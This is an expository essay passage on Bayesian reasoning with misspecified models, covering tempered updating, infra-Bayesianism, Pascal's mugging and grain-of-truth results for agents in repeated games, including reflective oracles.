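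With some families of priors, the agent's beliefs do converge to the truth, whatever it is. One such family treats the total probability of the outcomes 1, 2, 3 and so on as a stick. It breaks off a random piece for outcome 1, then a random piece of what remains for outcome 2, and so on. Convergence is a special property that the agent's designer has to supply, but it is easy to supply because any prior over the outcomes' probabilities can be closely approximated by one from this family.

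### The best hypothesis can lose

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tested the folk wisdom that a Bayesian with a wrong model will at least find the best approximation available. They used a common statistical task, predicting a number $Y$ from up to 50 other numbers. Under each of the agent's hypotheses, $Y$ is the sum of some of these numbers, each multiplied by a fixed coefficient, plus random noise that has the same spread everywhere.

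In the simulated data, a coin toss decided whether each data point was zero in every variable, including $Y$, or had $Y$ equal to a tenth of the sum of the first four variables, plus noise. About half of the points therefore had no noise, so the model's assumption of equal noise was false. The model was otherwise correct. One of its hypotheses had the right four variables with the right coefficients, was closest to the truth by the Kullback–Leibler measure, and gave the best predictions of $Y$.

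The agent took a long time to find the best hypothesis. It preferred models with many more variables, and over roughly the first 100 data points its squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis. It also overestimated how good its predictions were. With 50 variables it eventually recovered, but with 100 it took much longer. This suggests that it might never recover if the number of variables were unlimited. Grünwald and van Ommen didn't prove this, though Grünwald and John Langford had proved a similar result for a more artificial problem. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the zeros and kept the noise equal, the agent did very well.

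The loss bound held throughout, and it helps to explain the failure. When half the data are noisy and half are noiseless, a blend of several bad hypotheses can fit them better than any single hypothesis that assumes the same noise everywhere. The blend therefore has a low logarithmic loss, possibly lower than that of the best hypothesis, and Bayes' rule gives weight to the hypotheses in it. But the average of their predictions for $Y$ is poor, so a guarantee about logarithmic loss is of little use to an agent that cares about getting $Y$ right.

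Several popular non-Bayesian ways of choosing the number of variables, including cross-validation, also had severe problems with these data, so it would be unfair to blame Bayesian methods alone. Grünwald and van Ommen call their own data "evilly chosen" and leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

### Tempered updating

One way to protect an agent with a wrong model is to make it learn more slowly. Tempered updating raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, the learning rate:

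$$P_\eta(h \mid e) \propto P(e \mid h)^{\eta}\,P(h)$$

Setting $\eta = 1$ gives Bayes' rule, and with $\eta = 0$ the agent never learns anything. With $\eta = 1/2$, two observations count as much as one does under Bayes' rule.

The rate is hard to choose. Grünwald and van Ommen use a method called SafeBayes, which tries a range of rates between 1 and 1/256. For each rate, it goes through the data in order and measures how well one hypothesis, drawn at random from the posterior so far, would have predicted the next point. It then picks the rate with the lowest total loss. Because this test scores hypotheses one at a time, bad hypotheses can't score well just because their blend predicts well. In the experiments with the zeros, SafeBayes did about as well as one could hope, needing roughly twice as many data points as it would have without them. When the model was correct, SafeBayes was usually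 only slightly worse than Bayes' rule. Choosing the rate in the ordinary Bayesian way, by how well the blend predicts, failed badly.

With the fair coin, a fixed learning rate only delays the point at which the odds become extreme. At a rate of 0.1, each toss changes the odds by a factor of 1.12 instead of 3, but after 10,000 tosses an imbalance of 100 between heads and tails is typical, and that still produces odds of 59,049 to 1. To prevent this, the rate has to keep falling. If it falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ tosses, then about two thirds of the time the odds stay between 1 to 3 and 3 to 1, and the forecast stays between 0.375 and 0.625. However, the agent would be slower to recognise a coin that did land heads three times in four.

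Jewson reviews several methods for setting the rate, and notes that a single rate can't in general correct the agent's uncertainty about every quantity at once. Some statisticians go further and replace the likelihood with another measure of fit, chosen for the task and less sensitive to outliers. The justification is that one can derive Bayes' rule as the best compromise between fitting the data and staying close to the prior, without assuming that any hypothesis is true. Using a different measure of fit in that derivation gives a different rule.

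However, an agent that tempers its updates no longer follows Bayes' rule, so someone who knows its learning rate in advance can construct a Dutch book against it, a set of bets made at different times that together guarantee a loss. The agent accepts this vulnerability in exchange for being less confident when all of its hypotheses are wrong.

### Infra-Bayesianism

In Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single distribution, so it can leave part of the world undescribed. (Appel also writes as Diffractor.) Kosoy's example is an endless string of bits in which every second bit is zero and the others could be anything. A Bayesian has to assign probabilities to the other bits, even if no computer could predict them. An infra-Bayesian can use the set of all distributions in which every second bit is zero, which leaves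 the other bits unspecified. The sets must be convex, meaning that they also contain every weighted average of their members.

The agent has no probabilities with which to average over the members of a set, so it judges each policy (a plan for what to do in every situation) by the worst of them. It still gives each set $\Psi_i$ a prior weight $w_i$, and chooses the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

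$$\sum_i w_i \,\min_{\mu \in \Psi_i} E_{\mu,\pi}[U]$$

where $E_{\mu,\pi}[U]$ is the expected utility of following $\pi$ if $\mu$ is true. If every set contains a single distribution, this is ordinary expected utility.

An infra-Bayesian could describe the fair coin by the set of all processes in which the chance of heads is always between one quarter and three quarters. In the worst case, a ticket that pays a dollar on heads is worth 25 cents, and so is one that pays a dollar on tails. The agent therefore turns down the bookmaker's 74-cent tickets, but it also turns down a 30-cent ticket, even though that ticket is worth 50 cents on average.

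Gelb gives a similar example with an opponent who chooses the bets. Bob is a Bayesian who thinks that each of two yes-or-no questions has an even chance of either answer. He wins $1.10 if he answers correctly and loses $1 if he doesn't, which looks favourable. But the opponent can predict his answers and picks a question that he gets wrong, if there is one. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. An infra-Bayesian whose set includes every way of picking the question declines to bet. Bob would decline too if he suspected how the opponent chose, but Gelb argues that he would then have to believe that his answer somehow affects which answer is correct.

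Applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set can make the agent abandon its original plan. Suppose the plan accepts a modest result in one situation to avoid a disaster in another. If the agent finds itself in the first situation and updates this way, it stops taking the disaster into account and has no reason to accept the modest result. Kosoy and Appel keep the agent to its plan by attaching two numbers to each distribution. One is how probable the agent's present situation was, and the other is the value of what would have happened in the situations that observation has ruled out.

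### What worst-case reasoning buys

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove upper bounds on the regret of an agent that learns which set describes its environment. In each round, every set allows a range of outcomes for each action, and an adversary may choose among them based on everything that has happened so far. Regret is how far the agent's total reward falls short of what it could have guaranteed if it had known the right set from the start.

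For an agent that plays $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, in an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, their bound on regret grows as

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A T}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Playing 100 times as many episodes multiplies the bound by about 10, so the loss per episode falls to about a tenth. The best previous bound grew with $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$, and would have risen about 22-fold. If several sets are true, the agent does about as well as the most favourable of them promises, or better.

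This weakens realizability but doesn't remove it, as Appel and Kosoy acknowledge. One of the sets must still contain whatever the environment does. The set of all possible distributions always does, but its worst case is usually so bad that the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. A useful set must therefore exclude some distributions, and the agent may exclude the wrong ones. The objection about computation also applies to infra-Bayesianism, because the algorithm behind the new bound isn't efficient, and nobody knows whether an efficient one can achieve the same bound.

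Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. It handles simple problems with no long-term planning. In their main test, the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, one that pays out 70% of the time and one that pays out 30% of the time. In risky worlds, the agent also has a small chance of losing 1,000 points when it plays the better machine. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world and prepares for the worst. The table compares it with a Bayesian agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

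| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disastrous results of a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but the same approach led to large losses when most worlds were safe. In both cases, a Bayesian with an accurate prior had median regret at least as low as the infra-Bayesian agent's. The experiment also doesn't test what happens when a hypothesis is missing, since even the badly wrong prior gave risky worlds a probability of 1%.

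In another of their tests, one machine pays out between 30% and 70% of the time and the other between 40% and 80%, and an unknown mechanism can change the odds in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4 points a round. It would keep doing so even if the first machine paid more for a million rounds, because an adversary might be setting a trap. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, and it is if there may be an adversary. But an agent that treats every gap in its knowledge this way will miss a lot of reward.

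### Hypotheses that someone else supplies

A person with a wrong list of hypotheses would normally extend it. A bounded agent can't start with every hypothesis, so it has to add some later, and it will hear many of them from other people. One argument against such agents is about a "Naive Agent", which adds every new hypothesis it reads to its list, gives it the most sensible prior it can, and then updates and acts like any Bayesian.

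An agent that adds a hypothesis to its list when a speaker mentions it is vulnerable at that step. Bayes' rule can't raise the hypothesis's probability from zero, because it multiplies the old probability. The agent has to use some other rule, and the speaker decides when it applies. The agent ignores the enormous number of equally improbable hypotheses that nobody has mentioned, so its list fills up with the improbable ones that speakers wanted it to consider.

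Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. The first pays 100 if a certain claim is true, and the second pays 100 if it is false. The agent thinks the claim has a 20% chance of being true, so it prefers the second action. A speaker then points out a possibility the agent had overlooked, under which the claim would have a 60% chance of being true. If the agent gives this possibility a probability of 0.1 and scales down everything else to make room, the probability of the claim rises to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 24%, which is too low to change its choice. But if the speaker keeps adding possibilities of the same kind, the fourteenth raises the probability above 50%, and the agent switches to the first action. Even if 0.1 is a reasonable probability for each one, the agent goes wrong because nobody mentions the possibilities that would make the claim less likely.

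Defenders can answer that a one-sided series of arguments misleads people too, and that a sensible agent updates on the fact that someone made a statement rather than simply accepting the statement. If a salesman would praise a car whether or not it was any good, his praise is no evidence that the car is good. This is sound advice for an agent that already has a probability for the hypothesis, but an agent that has never considered the hypothesis must first find a probability to start from.

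### Pascal's mugging

At ordinary stakes the speaker needs many steps, but at high stakes one can be enough. The best-known case is Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named after Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God. A stranger asks for 100 dollars and promises in return something worth a billion. The agent thinks the promise has a one-in-a-million chance of being true. The expected gain from paying is

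$$10^{-6} \times 10^{9} - 100 = 900$$

so the agent pays, and would pay again the next day.

Paying the stranger might instead cause a loss of a billion, a hypothesis that nobody mentioned. If its probability is also one in a million, it contributes −1,000, and the total falls to −100. The agent's decision therefore depends on which of two equally improbable stories someone told it.

Always adding the opposite hypothesis may not solve the problem, because the stranger's statement may make the promise slightly more probable than its opposite. If the promise is more probable by a fraction $d$, the expected gain from paying is $1000d - 100$, so the agent should pay once $d$ exceeds a tenth. Nobody can reliably tell whether one absurd hypothesis is 10% more probable than another. If the stranger promises a trillion instead, a difference of 0.01% is enough to justify paying.

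The main reply is that utilities with no upper limit cause the problem, even for an agent with unlimited computation that could consider every hypothesis without waiting for anyone to mention it. Under the Solomonoff prior, adding a few bits to a program makes its weight only modestly smaller but can make the number it describes enormously larger. For example, $10^{10^{100}}$ takes only a handful of symbols to write. The products of weight and utility therefore grow instead of shrinking, and their sum has no definite value. Peter de Blanc proved this for a broad class of unbounded utility functions. If enormous losses are also possible, the sum can depend on the order in which the agent adds the terms.

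This reply is right that an upper limit on utility, rather than faster computers, helps with the enormous numbers. AIXI in its usual form has such a limit, because its rewards lie in a fixed range and its lifetime is finite. But in the example of the two actions, the speaker changed the agent's mind even though no payoff exceeded 100. So the argument against the Naive Agent still holds with bounded utilities, but only for agents that can't consider every hypothesis from the start.

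### Thresholds, caps and rules for new hypotheses

A bounded agent could ignore hypotheses below some probability threshold, cap the utility of any outcome, or do both. The table gives the expected gain from paying the stranger 100 for a promised billion when the threshold is one in 100,000 or the cap is one million.

| Probability of the promise | No protection | Threshold | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
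| 1 in 1,000,000 | 900 | −100 | −99 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 19,900 | 19,900 | −80 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 199,900 | 199,900 | 100 |

The threshold and the cap each stop the original mugging. A slightly more believable stranger gets past the threshold, and an even more believable one gets past the cap. Stricter limits would stop both strangers, but they would also block good advice. Suppose an engineer reports that a factory has a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that would cost a billion, and that a part costing 100 would prevent it. The sums are the same as in the mugging, and an agent with either protection refuses to buy the part.

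A threshold can also make the agent ignore a risk because of how it divides up its hypotheses. A risk of one in 10,000 is above the threshold, but if the agent divides it into 1,000 equally likely scenarios, each has a probability of one in ten million and the agent ignores them all. A cap is better protection because it doesn't depend on these divisions, but the agent still needs to know where to set it. A cap set at one extreme would make the agent impossible to persuade, while one set at the other would let anyone persuade it of anything. Choosing a value because it gives sensible answers means relying on common sense rather than the Bayesian calculation.

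Economists and philosophers have studied the same problem as "awareness growth". In 2013 Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, under which an agent that discovers a new possibility keeps the ratios between the probabilities of its old ones. If rain was twice as probable as snow before someone mentioned hail, it still is afterwards. The rule prevents some manipulation, because a speaker can't change the probabilities of old possibilities by suggesting a hypothesis that only divides them more finely. But if the hypothesis adds possibilities that the agent had left out, the rule doesn't determine how much probability they should get. The speaker with fourteen suggestions never broke the rule, because each suggestion scaled down all the old possibilities equally, and Pascal's mugger doesn't break it either.

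Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson argue that the rule is also too strict. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner was supposed to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. You hadn't thought of that, and the suggestion makes an affair less probable compared with an innocent friendship. This is a reasonable change of mind, but reverse Bayesianism forbids it because it alters the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities. A rule strict enough to stop every manipulator would therefore also rule out some reasonable changes of mind.

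The friend and the mugger have different reasons for speaking. A bounded agent could treat new hypotheses much as Eisenstat's agent treats theorems, by updating on the fact that someone announced them. It would ask how likely this person was to suggest this hypothesis if it were false. The mugger would make the promise either way, so the promise is no evidence, while a friend who suggests a party may know something. To judge this, the agent needs a good model of the speaker, who may be at least as clever as the agent and may be modelling the agent too.

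## Can Bayesian agents predict others as complex as themselves?

To judge why a stranger is making an offer, an agent has to predict the stranger, who may be predicting the agent in turn. The convergence theorem applies to this case if the agent's prior gives positive probability to the stranger's strategy. But that strategy depends on what the stranger expects the agent to do, so each prior has to cover a strategy that itself depends on the other prior. Game theorists have worked on this problem since the early 1990s and have shown that many natural priors fail to meet this requirement.

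### When each prior covers the other player

Suppose two players play the same simple game repeatedly. Each knows their own payoffs and sees the other's past moves, and both care less about later rounds. A strategy specifies what to do after every possible history of play, possibly by tossing a coin. A Bayesian player has a prior over the other's strategies and plays a best response to it, a strategy with the highest expected total payoff.

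Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if each player gives the other's actual strategy a positive prior probability, however small, both learn to predict how the game will go. They called this condition, which is realizability applied to games, a grain of truth. If one player tosses a fair coin every round, the other's forecast of heads approaches one half. Play also comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only their own.

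*Belief Learning*, a survey of such models, qualifies this result. The equilibrium is of the whole repeated game, which has a great many equilibria when the players are patient. The players also learn to predict only what actually happens, and each may be wrong forever about how the other would respond to a move that nobody makes. For example, two players could keep fighting because each wrongly believes that the other would never accept a truce.

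Priors with a grain of truth do exist for some games. In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player considers only "grim triggers", strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or forever, but defect permanently once the other player defects. After any defection, all these strategies defect forever, so the best response is to do the same. Before that, the best response is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect first. This is also a grim trigger, so whatever their priors over these strategies, each player's best response is a strategy the other considers. The players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

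However, as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, the list stops working if we add tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. A player who has defected may now want to try cooperating again, in case the opponent is playing tit for tat and will cooperate in return. No strategy on the list does this after both players have defected.

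### Why best responses escape the prior

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins if the sides are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium of a single round is for both to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability.

Suppose each player treats the other as a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally likely at first. Their forecasts follow Laplace's rule. Each plays the side more likely to win according to the forecast, and heads if there is a tie. The first twelve rounds go as follows.

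| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher | H | H | H | T | T | T | T | T | T | T | H | H |
| Mismatcher | H | T | T | T | T | T | H | H | H | H | H | H |

The matcher's choices come in runs of 3, 7 and 11, and the mismatcher's in runs of 1, 5, 9 and 13. Anyone watching would notice the pattern, but the players can't, because each assumes the other is a coin with a fixed bias. That assumption is false, because each player's choices depend on what the other has done so far.

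A broader prior has the same problem. If each player's prior covers every strategy that looks back at most ten rounds, the best response has to look back further. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why the players can't fix this by adding the missing strategy to their priors. If the mismatcher adds the matcher's actual strategy, the mismatcher's beliefs and best response change. The matcher must then add this new strategy, which changes the matcher's best response, and so on without end. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to priors over the class itself. The class of all computable strategies doesn't qualify, for much the same reason that AIXI's hypotheses don't include AIXI.

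### Nachbar's impossibility theorem

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed how general the difficulty is. In many repeated games, if the players' priors are diverse enough in a certain sense, each player chooses a strategy that the other was certain they would not play. Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, then proved that for a large class of games, no priors and sets of strategies can meet three conditions at once:

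- Learnability: if both players use strategies from their sets, they learn to predict the play.
- Diversity: if a set contains a strategy, the sets also contain certain simple variations on it, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
- Consistency: each player's set contains a best response to that player's prior.

The theorem applies only to some games. According to Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, no player may have an action that is always at least as good as the alternatives, which excludes the prisoner's dilemma. Seeing the other player's move first must also be an advantage. Matching pennies qualifies, because a player who sees the other's coin can always win. They also list a fourth condition, purity, which roughly requires that for every randomised strategy, the set contains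 a deterministic one that makes only moves the randomised one might have made.

Matching pennies shows how the conditions conflict. Suppose the matcher's set contains a best response. Purity lets us assume it is deterministic, since always picking one of several equally good moves is just as good as randomising. Diversity means the mismatcher's set contains the strategy that predicts each of the matcher's moves and shows the other side. If the two strategies meet, the mismatcher wins every round. Learnability means the matcher comes to predict this, and so expects to keep losing. But the matcher could win half the rounds by tossing a coin, so its strategy wasn't a best response.

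The argument resembles Putnam's, and the mismatcher corresponds to the contrary program. The table shows which conditions some familiar sets of strategies meet in matching pennies.

| Strategies the players consider | Learnable? | Diverse? | Contains best responses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins with a fixed bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strategies that look back at most ten rounds | Yes | Yes | No |
| All computable strategies | Yes | Yes | No |
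| All strategies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Only the Nash equilibrium strategies | Yes | No | Yes |

The theorem still holds if players only come close to a best response. But it concerns their priors and doesn't imply that play goes badly. *Belief Learning* notes that when players use Laplace-style forecasts and optimise only approximately, their play approaches an approximate equilibrium in matching pennies and every other game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, even though their priors leave out the truth. The survey also suggests that the three conditions together may be too much to demand of sensible beliefs.

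### Foster and Young's uncertain payoffs

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) reach a similar conclusion from an assumption about payoffs. They add a small random amount to each payoff in a game such as matching pennies. The amounts come from a continuous distribution, so no exact value has positive probability. Both players are perfectly rational, and each knows their own payoffs but not the other's.

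Suppose that winning with heads pays the matcher 1.01 instead of 1, and that the matcher cares only about the current round. The two sides are equally good only if the matcher's forecast probability $p$ of heads satisfies $1.01p = 1 - p$, so $p$ must be $1/2.01$, or about 0.4975. At any other forecast, one side is strictly better and a rational matcher plays it for certain. There are only countably many possible histories, so the matcher can make only countably many forecasts. With probability one, none of them exactly equals the value that makes the two sides equally good. The same is true of the mismatcher, so neither player ever randomises.

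Suppose one player wins by matching the other's move, and the other wins by mismatching. If neither ever randomises, they can't both predict each other. If the mismatcher learned what the matcher would do, it would win every round. The matcher would then notice and do something else, making the mismatcher's prediction wrong. Foster and Young show that because of this feedback, a player's forecast of some action differs substantially from that action's actual probability in a positive fraction of rounds. With probability one, the players neither learn to predict each other nor converge to a Nash equilibrium.

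Other game theorists have replied that this standard for prediction is too strict. Suppose the matcher knows exactly how the mismatcher's strategy depends on the mismatcher's payoffs, but not what those payoffs are. The mismatcher's moves then look random to the matcher, with roughly the equilibrium probabilities. According to *Belief Learning*, each player keeps learning about the other's payoffs but never learns enough to work out the next move. The players can converge in this weaker sense, and an observer who knew the payoffs but not the strategies would think they were playing an equilibrium. This seems a reasonable standard for prediction, but the players must still start with suitable beliefs about each other's strategies.

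### Reflective oracles

If two players each run the other's program to predict its move, neither gets an answer, because the matcher's program simulates the mismatcher's, which simulates the matcher's, and so on. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* in which a man tries to guess which of two cups his opponent has poisoned by reasoning about what the opponent thinks he thinks.

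In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a hypothetical device, called a reflective oracle, that avoids the regress. It answers questions about randomised programs that may themselves consult the oracle. Given a program $T$, an input $x$ and a threshold $p$, the oracle in effect reports whether $T$ outputs 1 on $x$ with a probability greater than $p$.

Let $\lambda_T(1 \mid x)$ and $\lambda_T(0 \mid x)$ be the probabilities that $T$ outputs 1 and 0 when it has access to the oracle $O$. In the version that Wyeth and colleagues use, $O$ is reflective if for every $T$ and $x$ there is a number $q$ such that

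$$\lambda_T(1 \mid x) \;\le\; q \;\le\; 1 - \lambda_T(0 \mid x)$$

$$O(T, x, p) = 1 \ \text{ if } p < q, \qquad O(T, x, p) = 0 \ \text{ if } p > q$$

The answer can be random only if $p = q$. If $T$ always finishes, the two bounds coincide and $q$ is the true probability of a 1. Otherwise, $q$ can lie anywhere between the bounds. For example, if a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and runs forever the rest of the time, $q$ can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. In effect, the oracle divides the remaining probability of 0.2 between the two outputs.

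An agent can find $q$ to any accuracy by asking whether it is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first answer, and so on. After ten questions, the agent knows $q$ to within a thousandth.

The obvious threat is a program that queries the oracle about the program's own output and then does the opposite. Suppose $T$ queries whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0. The oracle can't always answer 1, because $T$ would then never output 1, or always answer 0, because $T$ would then always output 1. It must therefore answer at random, which it may do only if $T$ outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. This requires the oracle to answer 1 half the time. With a threshold of 0.3, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7, so that $T$ would output 1 with probability 0.3.

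The lamp wired to an agent's memory behaved like $T$, but no forecast was right because the lamp responded to the exact forecast. If the lamp could only query a reflective oracle about the forecast, it would come on half the time, and a forecast of one half would be correct. Logical induction similarly requires traders' orders to change continuously with the prices. Both methods work because nothing in the world can respond sharply to an exact probability.

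### Why reflective oracles exist

It is easy to give a consistent answer about one contrarian program, but a reflective oracle must give consistent answers about infinitely many programs that all query it. The proof that such an oracle exists uses a fixed-point theorem related to the one John Nash used to prove that games have equilibria.

Suppose the oracle only has to handle the contrarian program $T$, and answers 1 with probability $r$. If $r$ is below one half, $T$ outputs 1 more than half the time, so the rules require the oracle to answer 1. If $r$ is above one half, they require it to answer 0. At exactly one half, they allow it to answer 1 with any probability. A graph of the allowed probabilities against $r$ therefore runs along the top, drops vertically at one half, and continues along the bottom. The vertical piece crosses the diagonal, where the allowed probability equals $r$,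 so answering 1 with probability one half satisfies the rules. If the oracle couldn't randomise, the graph would have no vertical piece and would jump over the diagonal.

When all queries are considered together, each point is a list of answer probabilities, one for each query. The list determines how every program behaves, and therefore which lists the rules allow. The allowed lists always form a nonempty convex set, and wherever a small change in the list makes this set jump, a connecting piece like the vertical one fills the gap. An extension of Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to infinitely many dimensions then guarantees that some list is among those it allows, and such a list is a reflective oracle.

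The proof gives no way of finding the oracle, but Leike and colleagues gave an algorithm that approaches one. It puts all queries in order and builds the oracle in stages. At stage $k$ it has answers to the first $k$ queries, rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$, and it runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps to check for violations of the rules. If it can't extend the answers to the next stage without a violation, it goes back and tries different earlier answers. Each stage has only finitely many options, and the existence proof guarantees that some sequence of answers can be extended forever, so the algorithm revises each stage only finitely often. Its answers therefore converge, which makes the resulting oracle limit-computable.

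This also shows that reflective oracles can't solve the halting problem in general. If one could, a program with access to it could use the solution to calculate the oracle's answer about the program itself, instead of asking for it, and then do the opposite. The oracle could no longer avoid the contradiction by answering at random, because the program would be deterministic.

### A class that contains its own best responses

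Leike and colleagues, and later Wyeth and colleagues, consider all strategies that a randomised program can carry out with access to one particular reflective oracle. This class includes every computable strategy. It solves the grain of truth problem because it also contains two things that the class of computable strategies doesn't.

One is a mixture of the whole class. No program can mix all computable strategies, because it can't tell which programs will never produce a move. The oracle removes this obstacle by filling in the missing probabilities. For every strategy $\pi$ in the class there is then a constant $c > 0$ such that the mixture $\zeta$ satisfies

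$$\zeta \;\ge\; c\,\pi$$

on every sequence of moves. A player who uses $\zeta$ to forecast the opponent therefore learns to predict any opponent in the class.

The other is a best response to these forecasts. Let $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ be the expected values of two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Exact ties, which caused trouble for AIXI, are harmless here. A player with the oracle can write a program that outputs 1 with probability

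$$\frac{V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1}{2}$$

and ask whether this is greater than one half. If $\alpha$ is better, the oracle answers 1, and if $\beta$ is better, it answers 0. If they are equal, the answer may be random, but then either action is a best response. With more actions, the player compares them in pairs.

Wyeth and colleagues use this to prove that, in any computable repeated game, Bayesian players who know the game will satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition and approach an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about later rounds end up choosing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian agent never needs to randomise. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers when heads and tails have equal value.

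The class escapes Nachbar's theorem because it lacks purity. Suppose that in round $t$ a player queries the oracle about the $t$-th program and does the opposite of the oracle's answer. If that program is deterministic, the player's move in that round is certain to differ from the program's. Every deterministic strategy in the class appears in the list of programs, so each one in some round makes a move that this player would never make.

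Foster and Young's argument fails for a different reason. It adds random real numbers to the payoffs, and no program could calculate those numbers, while the class contains only games and strategies that programs can run with the oracle's help. The oracle also sets the probabilities for programs that never finish, which affects the players' expected values and can make two actions exactly equal in value. This reply is consistent, but it relies on an exact tie that Foster and Young's random payoffs would break.

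### When the players don't know the game

Kalai and Lehrer assumed that the players know the rules and their own payoffs. If they must learn these too, Bayesian players can fail to converge even with a grain of truth. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players play matching pennies without knowing it. Each has a "dogmatic" prior, which gives a high probability to the hypothesis that departing from a certain routine will lead to zero reward forever.

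The matcher's routine is heads, heads, tails, repeated forever, and the mismatcher's is always heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and the mismatcher one third. Either could win every round by responding to the other's routine. But suppose the mismatcher is 90% sure that any change would be disastrous. It then expects to win at most 10% of rounds on average if it changes, compared with 33% if it keeps to its routine. Both players predict perfectly what will happen if they keep to their routines, so they never see evidence against the dogmatic hypothesis that change is disastrous. The same failure to explore can also keep an agent that is alone in its environment from finding a better policy.

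Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, avoids this trap. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its posterior probabilities, rather than averaging over all of them, and acts for a while as if it were true. Then it draws again. It must keep to each hypothesis long enough to learn something, so it continues until later rewards matter very little. If each reward counts for 1% less than the one before, the rewards after the first 459 steps carry only about 1% of the total weight. The agent lengthens these periods over time. In the example, the mismatcher would ignore the dogmatic hypothesis in about one draw in ten and would soon find that nothing terrible happens.

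Leike and colleagues prove that if all players use Thompson sampling over a class like the one above, extended to environments, then for any margin $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that a given player's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response tends to one. This holds in every computable game with any finite number of players, including long games that never repeat. The players don't need to know the rules, or even that other players exist. Their strategies are limit-computable.

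However, a Thompson sampler is not fully Bayesian. It updates by Bayes' rule but doesn't maximise expected utility, since it sometimes acts on a hypothesis it considers unlikely. If the dogmatic hypothesis were true, the mismatcher would lose all future reward by experimenting. This outcome would still satisfy the theorem, because every strategy is a best response when no reward is left to gain.

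### The reflective universal inductor

If a program might never produce an output, a reflective oracle may assign the probability of that happening to either possible output. A mixture of all programs then includes some arbitrary forecasts unrelated to the programs' simplicity. The Solomonoff prior doesn't have this flaw, because programs that print nothing contribute nothing. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes an alternative closer to Solomonoff's idea, in which the oracle answers questions about the mixture itself instead of about individual programs.

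Let $\rho$ be a weighted mixture of all programs of a certain kind, each of which may consult the oracle. A query consists of a possible next bit $b$, a threshold $p$ and a history $h$. The oracle must answer 1 if $\rho(b \mid h) > p$ and 0 if $\rho(b \mid h) < p$, and it may answer at random if $\rho(b \mid h) = p$. The definition is circular, since the oracle reports on a mixture of programs that use the oracle, but the paper proves that such an oracle exists for every suitable prior. The mixture $\rho$, called the reflective universal inductor, learns to predict any world that such a program can generate, including worlds that contain agents who use $\rho$ to make predictions.

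| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a query is about | One program's output | The whole mixture's forecast |
| Programs that never answer | The oracle fills in their output | They contribute nothing |
| Agents' priors | May differ | Must be the same |
| Queries for each bit of output | No limit | A limit set in advance |
| Planning | Can cover the whole future | Covers a finite number of steps |

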